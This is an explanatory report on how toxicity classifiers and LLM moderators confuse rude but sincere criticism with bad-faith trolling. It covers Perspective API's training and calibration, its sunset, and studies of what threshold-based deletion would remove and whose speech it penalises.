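# Telling rude critics from bad-faith trolls in automated moderation

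## Rudeness and bad faith are two different things

Automated moderation is the use of software to decide whether an online comment appears, moves down the page, waits for a human reviewer or is removed. Newspapers, forums and social networks rely on it because they receive far more comments than their staff can read. The software is usually either a toxicity classifier or an LLM moderator. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on human ratings to give a text a toxicity score, usually between 0 and 1. An LLM moderator is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is given a written policy and asked whether a text breaks it.

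Bad-faith commenters have no interest in the discussion and want to provoke people, wear them out or drag them off the subject. Practised ones can do this politely, and plenty of rude commenters are sincere and have a point, yet moderators often treat rudeness and bad faith as one problem. Unlike most rudeness, bad faith often does not show in the wording of a single comment.

### Words for rude speech

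Most classifiers score toxicity. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Google's free scoring service Perspective API, defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition combines a tone, a fault of reasoning and an effect that depends on the reader. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue that this effect is not even stable. They cite work by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds and found that those people then spent less time there. The finding weakens the definition but doesn't refute it, because time on a feed is not quite the same as staying in a discussion.

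Scholars of political communication have tried to separate bad manners from real harm, but have ended up using one word for both. Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, used "impoliteness" for breaches of etiquette such as name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm and shouting in capitals, and "incivility" for speech that threatens democracy, denies other people their freedoms or stereotypes social groups. Her coders rated 59 of 268 messages from ten political newsgroups impolite and 38 uncivil, with 80 in at least one category. So 17 were both, and the other 21 uncivil messages were polite. Her bar for incivility was low, since a hostile use of the label "liberal" could be enough.

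Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* instead uses "incivility" for roughly what Papacharissi calls impoliteness, a matter of tone that comes from features such as swear words or insults, which could be deleted without changing the substance. It uses "intolerance" for speech that attacks people's rights or standing because of the group they belong to. From here on, this report uses both terms in Rossini's sense. Incivility is rude or disrespectful form, whatever point the writer is making, while intolerance can be expressed in rude or polite words. Substance is a claim, reason, piece of evidence or real question that bears on the matter under discussion.

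Rossini's coders read 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, taken from Facebook and the news sites themselves. They judged 37.8% of the comments uncivil and 7.8% intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil. Comments were also about 61% more likely to be uncivil when commenters gave reasons for their opinions. The coders recorded whether commenters tried to explain their opinions, but did not judge how good the explanations were.

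The overlap between incivility and intolerance can be much larger. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) applied the same distinction to 2,030 memes and found 13% uncivil but tolerant, 6% intolerant but civil, and 31% both. About 70% of the uncivil memes were therefore also intolerant, compared with roughly a tenth of Rossini's uncivil comments on Brazilian news stories, so rudeness was a much better clue to intolerance in the memes than in the comments. The likeliest reason is that the memes came from a benchmark built to test hate detection, in which more than a third of the items are hateful.

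Rossini's deletion test is also less clear-cut in practice than in theory. Deleting "you idiot" from a complaint leaves the complaint intact, but deleting "lying" from "the mayor is lying about the count" removes the accusation, which is the point of the sentence. Papacharissi and Rossini nonetheless both classify accusations of lying as rude.

### Good faith, bad faith and trolling

Good and bad faith depend on the writer's aim. Under Wikipedia's guideline *Assume good faith*, editors presume that other people are not deliberately trying to hurt the project, even when their actions harm it. By the same standard, a commenter can be wrong, ill-informed and infuriating and still be there in good faith. Commenters act in bad faith when they take part for some purpose other than the discussion, such as provoking, exhausting or derailing the others.

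Some writers use a narrower test that requires deceit. The forum post *"Bad faith" means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* holds that a person argues in bad faith only by deliberately misstating their beliefs or intentions. *Sincere and Insincere Arguing* (Dalla Rosa and Mancini, 2024) draws a related distinction between two ways of arguing. Only the wider test counts a commenter who drops into a thread to hurl insults, hiding nothing, as acting in bad faith. That test suits moderation better because open provocation wrecks threads too.

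Trolling is bad-faith conduct meant to provoke or disrupt, and it can be rude or polite. The linguist Claire Hardaker based her definition on what users themselves meant by the word. For *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication* (2010), she searched 186,470 posts from a newsgroup about horses and sorted more than 2,000 uses of "troll" and related words. She found four themes: deception, aggression, disruption and success, meaning whether anyone takes the bait. Her "troller" poses as a sincere member of the group but really wants to cause disruption or conflict for fun.

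A later version from Hardaker (2013), in *Researching online abuse*, describes trolling as the deliberate "(perceived)" use of impoliteness or aggression, deception or manipulation to set up a conflict, typically for amusement. Aggression is now one means among several. Her six trolling strategies range from death threats to digression, such as telling members of a Darwin newsgroup to find Jesus. The linguist Hopkinson likewise lists steering a forum off topic as a possible result of trolling.

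The word "perceived" is there because admitting to trolling usually defeats its purpose. Hardaker found a single open declaration of intent in the horse newsgroup. In her later collection of 80 million words, confessions made up about one in a thousand examples of people talking about trolling. Almost all of this evidence therefore comes from users who suspected someone, and users get it wrong. Newcomers who do not know a group's customs look like trolls, and so do lonely or distressed people. Some trolls in the horse newsgroup also posed as hopeless beginners with a sick animal, and members who suspected a hoax answered anyway in case the horse was real.

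Hardaker notes that since 2010 people have applied "trolling" to anything from blunt disagreement to threats of murder. A user who reports a "troll" may therefore only be reporting a critic.

### Four comments on a traffic study

Suppose a city wants to turn a car lane into a bus lane and publishes a traffic study in support, and the local paper opens its comment section. The four comments below are invented, and so are the motives behind them, which a real moderator could not look up.

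| | Good faith | Bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite** | Comment 1: "The study counted cars for one week in July, when the schools are closed. Could the city repeat the count in October before it decides?" | Comment 4: "Thanks for sharing! Before we get to the results, could someone explain how we know that traffic counts are accurate at all? I'd hate for us to argue over unproven numbers." |
| **Rude** | Comment 2: "What idiot counts cars in July? The schools are shut. This study is garbage. Do the damn count again in October." | Comment 3: "Ha, the bus people are crying again. Get a life, you pathetic clowns." |

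The writers of comments 1 and 2 both argue that the city should count again because a July count misses the school traffic. Comment 2 is rude dissent, which is substantive disagreement expressed rudely but in good faith. Comment 3 has no substance, and its writer wants a fight. The writer of comment 4 has already had this question answered twice and wants to keep everyone busy answering it a third time.

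The grid is a simplification. A furious resident could post comment 3 and mean it, and a sincere newcomer could write comment 4 word for word. Bad faith behind comment 4 would show in the writer's other conduct, such as asking again after a good answer, and not in the comment itself. Intolerance does not fit the grid either. A person may say politely and sincerely that people on welfare should not vote, which is one of Rossini's examples of intolerance, and many sites would want to act on that comment regardless of its tone or the writer's motives.

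A system that responds only to tone passes comments 1 and 4 and flags comments 2 and 3. It is right about comments 1 and 3. It is wrong to flag comment 2, in which a resident spotted the flaw in the study, and to pass comment 4, which came from the time-waster. If a site forbids all insults, the flag on comment 2 is correct under its rules, but readers still miss the point about July unless someone else made it politely.

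### From comment to action

Sites differ in the details, but an automated moderation pipeline generally has five steps.

1. Text goes in. Often this is the comment alone, without the thread or the writer's history. Perspective API works this way, and as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the same words then get the same score wherever they appear.
2. The software returns a score or a verdict. A classifier might give comment 2 a toxicity of 0.8. An LLM moderator might answer that it breaks the rule against personal attacks.
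3. For a score, the site needs a threshold, a cut-off above which it does something. If the threshold is 0.7, a comment at 0.8 is over the line. Nothing in the score itself dictates the number, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers who use Perspective often pick one study by study without reporting it.
4. The site acts. It may delete the comment, hold it for a human, warn the writer, or downrank the comment, which means leaving it up but showing it lower or behind an extra click.
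5. The writer may appeal, and a person or a second system looks again.

Appeals mostly correct one kind of mistake. The writer of comment 2 has a reason to appeal, provided that the site has told them what it did. The writer of comment 4 has no such reason, and the other people in the thread can only report the comment, with no guarantee that the site will act.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable comment that the system flags, and a false negative is a violating comment that it misses. Suppose the thread grows to 100 comments, with 60 like comment 1, 20 like comment 2, 10 like comment 3 and 10 like comment 4. If the site's rules forbid bad faith but allow rudeness, 20 of these comments are violations. A system that detects rudeness perfectly, and nothing else, flags 30 comments, of which 10 are violations and 20 are false positives. It also misses the 10 comments like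 comment 4, which are false negatives.

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are real violations, in this case 10 out of 30, or a third. Recall is the share of real violations that get flagged, in this case 10 out of 20, or a half. The system judged 70 out of 100 comments correctly, but 60 of those were comments that nobody would have flagged.

Changing the threshold does not fix the problem. A higher threshold would let the angriest residents back in, along with the people insulting them. A threshold low enough to catch comment 4 would also flag every ruder comment, which is nearly the whole thread. Better rudeness detection would not help either, because detection is already perfect in this example.

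Real systems can also lean heavily towards one kind of error. Herrmann and colleagues trained a small open model, LLaVA-1.6, on memes with the single label "hateful" or "neutral". Its miss rate on harmful memes was 74 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate on harmless ones. Training with separate labels for tone and content cut the gap to 42 points, which could reflect fewer misses, more false alarms or both.

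All these figures presuppose that somebody knows which comments are the real violations. In practice researchers ask several people to label the same texts and check how far they agree, usually with kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, corrected for chance, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. The correction takes the agreement that the raters reached, subtracts what they would have reached by chance, and divides the result by the most they could have gained over chance:

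kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One expert and one trained non-expert on the meme project agreed about incivility on 71% of the memes, but with two possible labels they would have agreed on about 52.5% by chance. Their agreement exceeded chance by 18.5 points out of a possible 47.5, which gives a kappa of 0.39. The project's two experts agreed on 88%, for a kappa of 0.77. The annotators were judging tone, which is visible on the surface, and they had written definitions to work from. If we treat the expert's labels as correct, the non-expert mislabeled 29% of the memes.

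## How toxicity classifiers score a comment

A toxicity classifier learns from labels like these, so its scores depend on whom the developers asked and how they worded the question. The best-documented example is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. Rieder and Skop (2021) write in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that the project grew out of a meeting with women whom Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world, had tried to silence. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its users included the *New York Times*.

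### From ratings to a score

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have already posted. Jigsaw took its early material from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles, and later added text that websites were sending to Perspective for scoring. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed towards English.

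Rieder and Skop report that, for the original toxicity model, at least ten paid crowd workers then rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. The instructions defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this is looser than the public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away. Under the instructions either was enough, so a rater who found comment 2 rude but would happily have gone on arguing with its writer should have marked it toxic.

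The model has to predict the share of raters who call a comment toxic. In an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, so the model should predict a 70% chance that someone will find it toxic.

Lees and colleagues first gave their model general practice with language. They hid short stretches of text and made the model fill them in, drawing half the material from a store of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Then they trained it on the labelled comments with a standard penalty for wrong predictions. For a single comment the penalty is

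penalty = −[p × log(s) + (1 − p) × log(1 − s)]

where p is the target, such as 0.7, and s is the model's score. The penalty is smallest when s equals p. When the model cannot tell several comments apart, the score with the smallest total penalty is the average of their targets. A new comment therefore gets roughly the average rating of the comments that resemble it. Jigsaw described the score in similar terms on its early Conversation AI page, as a measure of similarity to comments that people had called toxic.

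### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective's documentation describes its score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that every reader recognises can score higher than a cruel remark that half of them miss.

A common threshold is 0.8. Perspective recommended it, according to *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020). It is also the default in the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on to a comment system for news sites. The add-on warns writers and rejects comments above the threshold.

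A toxicity score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that eight in ten people would object to the comment. Vidgen and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgement, using tweets to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They took 1,000 tweets spread evenly across the range of scores, had five trained annotators label each one, and used the majority label. Perspective ranked the tweets well, scoring a toxic tweet above a harmless one about 90% of the time. But a tweet with a score of 0.7 had only about a 20% chance of being judged toxic.

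The share of toxic comments could explain much of the gap. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, and real comment sections have far fewer. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million comments with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, and only 8% were toxic. Suppose that in the evenly split set a score of 0.7 means 7 toxic comments for every 3 harmless ones. Moving to a site with 8% toxic comments multiplies the toxic ones by 8/50 and the harmless ones by 92/50. The ratio becomes 1.12 to 5.52, and the chance that a comment at 0.7 is toxic falls to about 17%. The same calculation for 0.8 gives about 26%, so most of the comments just over the default threshold would be harmless.

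Small changes to the threshold also affect how many comments count as toxic. One candidate in the election data, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7.

On the Conversation AI page, Jigsaw advised against using Perspective for automated moderation because the models made too many errors. It suggested using the scores to help human moderators choose what to review. Andrew Losowsky, the head of Coral, told Rieder and Skop that he wanted the software to assist human moderators and encourage commenters to improve their behaviour. However, Coral's add-on rejects comments based on the score alone.

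### Why polite wording scores low

Jigsaw asked its raters to judge a comment's manner, not whether it made a claim or whether the claim was sound. The word "unreasonable" in their instructions could in principle cover bad reasoning, but a rater who sees a single comment without its thread has little basis for judging the reasoning.

Jigsaw also trained separate models for qualities such as "incoherent" and "unsubstantial", using 16 million moderated comments that the *New York Times* provided with its moderators' tags. Rudeness and a heated tone seem to have influenced these tags too, since Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that moderators had rejected most of the comments under one catch-all tag, "inflammatory". General toxicity remained Perspective's main score.

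Withholding the thread from raters also affects the labels. In a summary of its own research, Jigsaw reports that context can make a post look more or less toxic, and that a significant share of labels flip when raters don't see it. However, adding context did not improve the classifiers its researchers tested.

The model also learns shortcuts. Borkan and colleagues warn that machine learning systems "will often learn the simplest associations that can predict the labels". Swear words and insults are among the simplest, because they turn up in toxic comments on every subject. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 comments for which Perspective's score most exceeded people's ratings. In 82 of them, the cause was profanity that the raters did not mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although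 every rater found it not at all toxic. Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, also scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to its developers.

Such a classifier would probably pass comments 1 and 4 on the traffic study and flag comments 2 and 3, as a system that responds only to tone would. Comment 2 contains "idiot", "garbage" and "damn", and its point about the school holidays doesn't offset them. Most raters would call the comment rude, and Jigsaw trained the classifier to flag comments that raters would call rude.

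Comment 4 arguably meets the second half of Jigsaw's definition, since having to answer the same question a third time is a good reason to leave a discussion. But Jigsaw's raters did not see the threads, so the model could not learn to detect this kind of repetition from their labels.

Contempt can also get through if the writer avoids the usual vocabulary. Maiorova and Hadi P (2025) ran Detoxify on about 337,000 comments under political TikTok videos. "If she were able to read she could have prepared better" scored 0.0005, while "Shameful. What an ugly display of cruelty." scored 0.8. The second comment has no swear words, so angry words about a public act can be enough for a high score. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show that such scores occur but not how often. Perspective has made similar mistakes. *Critical Perspectives* (2023), which introduces a set of test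 sentences for the service, includes a sarcastic remark that was supposed to score high but got 10.8%.

Anyone who works this out can lower a score without changing the message. If the site warns people before they post, the writer of comment 2 may remove "idiot" and "damn", leaving something close to comment 1, which is good for everyone. But a troll can use the same warning to learn which words to avoid.

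### How far people disagree about toxicity

Combining ten ratings into one score hides disagreement between raters, and Kumar and colleagues found a lot of it. They asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

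That is a strict test, and the researchers had included many comments with middling Perspective scores, on which people agreed least in a pilot study, so disagreement over a random sample would be smaller. Still, raters split widely on some comments. One tweet called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. Even when all five raters thought a comment was toxic, they chose identical categories, such as insult or threat, for only 0.4% of those comments.

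Some of the disagreement follows from who the raters are. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who said religion was very important to them as for people who said it was not important. They were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. People who had only seen others attacked were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had got used to such attacks. Men and women did not differ significantly. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters with conservative and traditionalist attitudes rated vulgar language as more toxic. Hiring more such raters would presumably raise comment 2's score.

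Even among the comments that Perspective scored highest, at 0.9 or above, a majority of raters judged only about half to be at least moderately toxic.

One remedy is to let each reader set their own threshold, as Jigsaw did with Tune, a browser extension with a dial for how much toxicity to show. Kumar and colleagues estimated the potential benefit by asking participants whether they personally wanted to see each comment. The best single threshold matched 37% of the answers. Individual thresholds matched 68% on average, a reported improvement of 86%. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less, with a gain of about 21% for age groups and none for political ones.

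The 86% probably overstates how much personal thresholds help. The 37% for the shared threshold is a poor baseline, since a coin toss would match about half of the answers. Kumar and colleagues had chosen that threshold to maximise F1, which combines precision and recall but doesn't count comments rightly left alone. Each participant also rated only 20 comments, and the researchers describe no test of the personal thresholds on held-out comments. A threshold fitted to 20 answers will match those answers better than the next 20. For more than a fifth of participants, the best threshold was zero, which hides every comment.

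A personal dial has the same weakness as any other threshold, because a reader who turns it up to see comment 2 will probably see comment 3 too.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective stops working on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says this is because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service.

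Perspective is harder to replace for researchers who used it in published results than for websites. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They argue that the trouble began long before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without letting users pin a version or publishing a full list of changes. They cite Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models in a prominent benchmark's toxicity ranking.

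A newspaper would face the same problem if a comment it rejected in March would have passed in June under unchanged rules. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw adjusted the scores after updates so that 0.8 remained a useful cut-off. Even if the cut-off stayed useful overall, individual comments could still move across it.

Hartmann and colleagues also object that a whole field came to rely on one company's definition of toxicity. Jigsaw did not document who the raters were, so outsiders could measure bias in the scores but not trace its cause. Google and others also used Perspective to filter training text for language models, so systems that replace Perspective may reproduce some of its judgements. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

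After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rescore a text with it to check an old finding. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and rating guidelines. Researchers can use the saved scores for comparisons with the past, but not to score new text.

The replacements they examined also have weaknesses. Detoxify is trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of 13 categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the model's name. LLM moderators with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard, take the definition from a written policy. A site could therefore tell one to allow insults that come with an argument, though the model might not be able to follow such a rule.

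## Evidence that classifiers penalise tone and miss content

A few misjudged comments show that toxicity classifiers make mistakes about tone, but not how much a discussion loses when a site acts on their scores. Some researchers have compared classifiers' scores on existing text with human judgements, and others have calculated what a site would remove if it deleted everything above a threshold. Hardly any have observed a platform removing a comment, so most of the results describe what would happen if a site acted on the scores.

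### What a threshold of 0.8 would delete

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, estimated how much American political talk on Twitter would change if the platform deleted toxic tweets. They collected about 400 million tweets posted between 2014 and early 2022 by a random sample of American accounts, then drew 5 million political ones at random. They scored each tweet for toxicity with Perspective, deleted those above a given threshold and compared the remainder with the full set. As a control, they deleted the same number of tweets at random.

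To compare what the tweets were about, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Counting topics would not have been enough, because a platform could delete every tweet on one side of every debate and leave each topic's share unchanged. If each embedding is treated as a point, "The CEO resigned yesterday" and "The chief executive stepped down last night" are close together, and "A possum stole my hamburger" is far from both. Five million tweets form a cloud of points. Deleting tweets at random thins the cloud without changing its shape, while deleting them mainly from one region changes the shape.

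The Bhattacharyya distance measures that change. It depends on how far two distributions overlap, which is easiest to see with a few categories:

overlap = sum over all categories of √(share before × share after)

distance = −log(overlap)

Suppose a site has 100 tweets, 50 about taxes, 30 about health care and 20 about the police. If it deletes five, three and two of them respectively, the shares stay the same, the overlap is 1 and the distance is 0. If it deletes ten tweets about the police instead, the shares become 55.6%, 33.3% and 11.1%, the overlap falls to 0.992 and the distance rises to about 0.008. Embeddings don't come in ready-made categories, so Habibi and colleagues treated the cloud of embeddings as a bell curve in many dimensions. The distance then depends only on how far the cloud's centre has moved and how much its spread has changed.

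A threshold of 0.8 deleted about 3% of the tweets, or roughly 150,000. Deleting the same number at random left the distance at practically zero, but deleting the toxic ones increased it. Because the distance has no natural unit, the researchers compared this increase with an approximate worst case, in which they deleted the same number of tweets from the outer edge of the cloud. Deleting the toxic tweets caused about 20% as much distortion.

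A topic model, software that groups texts by subject, sorted the tweets into 67 topics such as taxes, guns and Canadian politics. Deleting the toxic tweets distorted the cloud about as much as deleting four randomly chosen topics did, on average, over 25 draws. Four topics held about 6% of the tweets, so the toxicity filter caused about the same distortion with half as many deletions.

The topic made up of insults would lose the most, and the debates about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter would also shrink considerably, though the comparison does not mean that these four subjects would disappear. About 96% of the distance came from the cloud's spread shrinking. The average tweet hardly moved, but the unusual ones were removed. Habibi and colleagues regard this as a loss of variety in opinion, since unusual tweets include positions that few people express. They also include threats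 and plain abuse. The researchers deliberately used a measure that treats all tweets alike, because they did not want to decide which content was worth keeping. It can therefore show that the debate got narrower but not that it got worse.

The result does not seem to be specific to Perspective. It held when the researchers used Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation service, tried other embedding models, weighted tweets by retweets, or switched to German and Italian tweets. A sizeable share of users had posted at least some toxic tweets, so these did not all come from a small group.

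The study is a simulation, and it estimates the effect of extra filtering on tweets that Twitter had already moderated. Of the 498,901 accounts in the original sample, about 66,000 were no longer active when the researchers collected the data. The researchers also took a score of 0.8 to mean that about 80% of users would object to the tweet. Vidgen and colleagues' work on British election tweets suggests that this is far too high. If so, many of the deleted tweets would have been acceptable to most readers.

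### Separating content from rude words

Deleting rude tweets also deletes rude words, and embeddings reflect style as well as subject. The distortion might therefore consist of missing swear words, which would matter little to most people. Habibi and colleagues checked this in two ways.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the tweets that scored above 0.5 to make them less toxic while changing as little else as possible. The average toxicity of these tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing the originals with the rewrites distorted the cloud less than deleting them did. Both methods remove most of the swear words, so if losing those words explained the distortion, both should have distorted the cloud equally. The difference means that part of what deletion removed was content.

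The advantage of rewriting was small for the highest-scoring tweets and grew as the threshold was lowered. Many of the highest-scoring tweets are only insults, so rewriting them preserves little. A site that deletes only the most extreme comments therefore loses less of value per deleted comment than one with a stricter filter.

For the second check, the researchers removed toxicity from the embeddings. They subtracted each rewrite's embedding from that of its original to see how rudeness shifts a tweet, then removed the ten main directions of those shifts from all the embeddings. Two tweets that differ only in rudeness should then have about the same embedding. Deleting toxic tweets still distorted the distribution of embeddings, though somewhat less than before. This check isn't independent of the first, because it uses the same rewrites, but the researchers got similar results when they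 removed the toxic component using the toxicity scores alone. People evidently discuss some subjects and opinions more angrily than others, so a filter for anger removes more of those tweets.

Habibi and colleagues also suggest rewriting as an alternative to deletion. Their examples show what it can and can't save:

- A writer who had cursed the Mexican government for ruining a beautiful country came out "really" disliking it for its "poor choices". The complaint survived.
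- A tweet that called the prophet Muhammad a paedophile and a murderer turned into a remark that people have described him in various ways. The accusation disappeared.
- A tweet proposing to put gay people, Black people, Mexicans and "uneducated birth control women" on an island together came back with more polite names for most of the groups and the same proposal.

In the last case, the rewrite removed the incivility but left the intolerance. The original scored only 0.57, so a site with a threshold of 0.8 would have left it up anyway. Rewriting also would not help with comment 4 on the traffic study, which wastes people's time politely and so contains no rude wording for the software to remove.

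The rewrites stayed very close to their originals, with an average similarity of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. That figure probably overstates how close they were, because all tweets share generic features that raise such similarities. Rewriting distorted debates about racism and the police the most, and debates about education and voting very little. It therefore works worst for some of the debates that a toxicity filter affects most.

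A statistical model predicted that the rewrites would get slightly more likes and retweets than the originals, but nobody posted them to test this. Writers may well object to software that changes their words and leaves their names on the result, and the researchers acknowledge that people could find it intrusive or manipulative.

They also use economic theory to explain why platforms neglect the loss of content. Someone who has two goals but can measure only one will work on that one. A platform can count toxic comments and report a decline, but it has had no comparable figure for the arguments it deleted.

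### Hostility in clean language

Contempt in clean language can score low on television, as it did in the TikTok comments. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, compared Perspective with human judgements of three American news programmes, using 51 transcripts from February 2019, 17 each from PBS NewsHour, The Rachel Maddow Show on MSNBC and Hannity on Fox News.

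One reader marked especially uncivil remarks in every transcript. Pairs of raters then read 219 passages of about 200 words and judged how rude, hostile, quarrelsome and agitated each one was. The researchers averaged these judgements into a score from 1 (most civil) to 10 (least civil). They also scored the same passages with Perspective, and counted how many speaker turns in each episode received a Perspective score of 0.5 or above.

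| Programme | Passages: human rating, 1–10 | Passages: Perspective, 0–1 | Uncivil turns per episode: human reader | Toxic turns per episode: Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannity (Fox) | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| Maddow (MSNBC) | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| NewsHour (PBS) | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

Human raters and Perspective both ranked Hannity as the least civil programme, but they ranked the other two in opposite orders. Hannity used the kind of insults found in the online comments Perspective was trained on, calling hostile journalists "psychos" and "too stupid to listen". The raters gave that passage 8.13 and Perspective gave it 0.80. Maddow used sarcasm. After the president suggested fireworks for the Fourth of July, her programme predicted that he would soon claim to have invented baseball, rap music and the summer holiday. The raters gave that passage 7.63, but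 Perspective gave it 0.10.

These raters were judging tone, and they found Maddow's sarcasm hostile. It is therefore more accurate to say that Perspective penalises blunt words than that it penalises tone. A skilled speaker can be as contemptuous as Hannity without using blunt words.

Perspective rarely made the opposite mistake on these passages. Only one passage that people rated as civil or borderline scored above 0.5. False alarms were more common on single turns, especially on PBS, where guests described crimes or quoted other people's insults. A teacher from a school where there had been a shooting told the programme that arming teachers was "the stupidest thing that I have ever heard in my life". Hede and colleagues list her remark among the PBS segments with offensive words. In her next sentence, she said that a gun in her classroom would not have helped that day.

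To find out which words raised the scores, the researchers put 2,671 words from the programmes into five harmless sentences, such as "I erased the word WORD from the page". They had judged 65 of the words offensive. For about half of these, all five sentences scored below 0.5, so Perspective was doing more than flagging offensive words. But some inoffensive words, including "killed", "rape", "hypocrisy" and "garbage", raised the score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher. Comment 2 calls the traffic study "garbage".

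Another 325 inoffensive words, including "lie", "fraud", "racism" and "you", raised the average score by a smaller amount. The threshold for this list was only about 0.11, compared with 0.09 for ordinary words, so none of them would get a comment removed by itself. But a critic accusing officials of fraud and lies would need several of them at once, and Hede and colleagues suspect that such combinations cause errors.

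Jigsaw built Perspective for online comments, so a poor result on television transcripts is weak evidence of how well it does that job. The researchers deliberately included many uncivil passages, covered one month of three programmes and used students from one university as raters. Perspective has also changed since then.

Evidence from tweets supports the same conclusion but is more limited. *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Bruns, 2024) consists of notes on a conference talk by Rossini, whose distinction between incivility and intolerance appears above. Rossini's team had students code more than 18,000 American and 24,000 British tweets about immigration, and ran them through a toxicity classifier. Bruns reports that profanity and insults scored highest, while discrimination, hostility and character assassination did not score highly, but gives no figures.

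The talk appears to draw on the dataset from *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022), which Rossini co-authored. It contains 40,136 tweets, each with any of six labels or none. Profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination count as incivility, and discrimination and hostility count as intolerance. Ten trained students labelled the tweets and settled disagreements by discussion. Discrimination was the most common label, applied to 10,437 tweets, while profanity was applied to 4,074. One of the profane tweets was just "FUCK ICE!", a crude opinion about the US immigration agency.

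The paper doesn't break down Perspective's scores by label, so it can't confirm the ranking in Bruns's notes. The researchers used Perspective to find potentially toxic tweets for about 60% of the sample, so polite discrimination with a low score was less likely to be included. Perspective therefore probably misses more of it than the dataset suggests.

Bianchi and colleagues also tested two classifiers built to detect hateful or offensive language. Both were fairly good at finding discrimination but poor at finding hostility or most kinds of incivility. A new model trained on the six labels did well on average, with an F1 of 0.77 out of 1. Software can evidently learn to separate rude speech from intolerant speech if its training labels distinguish the two.

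### Whose speech gets flagged

These errors affect speakers of some dialects more than others. Hede and colleagues cite several studies from 2019 and 2020, including one by Sap and colleagues (2019), which found that both human annotators and classifiers were more likely to label African American English as toxic because of dialect differences. These findings concern older datasets and models, and newer systems may do better. But the problem starts with the people who label the data, and if they misread a dialect, a model trained on their labels will too.

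A sentence can also score higher because of the people it mentions, whatever its tone. Hede and colleagues cite work by Hutchinson and colleagues in which "I am a blind person" scored significantly higher than "I am a tall person". Jigsaw had adjusted Perspective to stop identity words from raising scores, but "gay", "Muslim" and "women" still raised the score of at least one of the five harmless sentences to 0.5 or above. Abusive comments often mention these groups, so a model can learn to associate their names with abuse.

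Some groups also use insults affectionately. Researchers who ran Perspective on the tweets of prominent American drag queens found that it rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Linguists call this style mock impoliteness, and LGBTQ people use it among themselves partly to cope with hostility from outside. Perspective scored the words without information about who was talking to whom. White nationalists can set out their views without swearing. The comparison does not show that Twitter or anyone else removed the drag queens' tweets.

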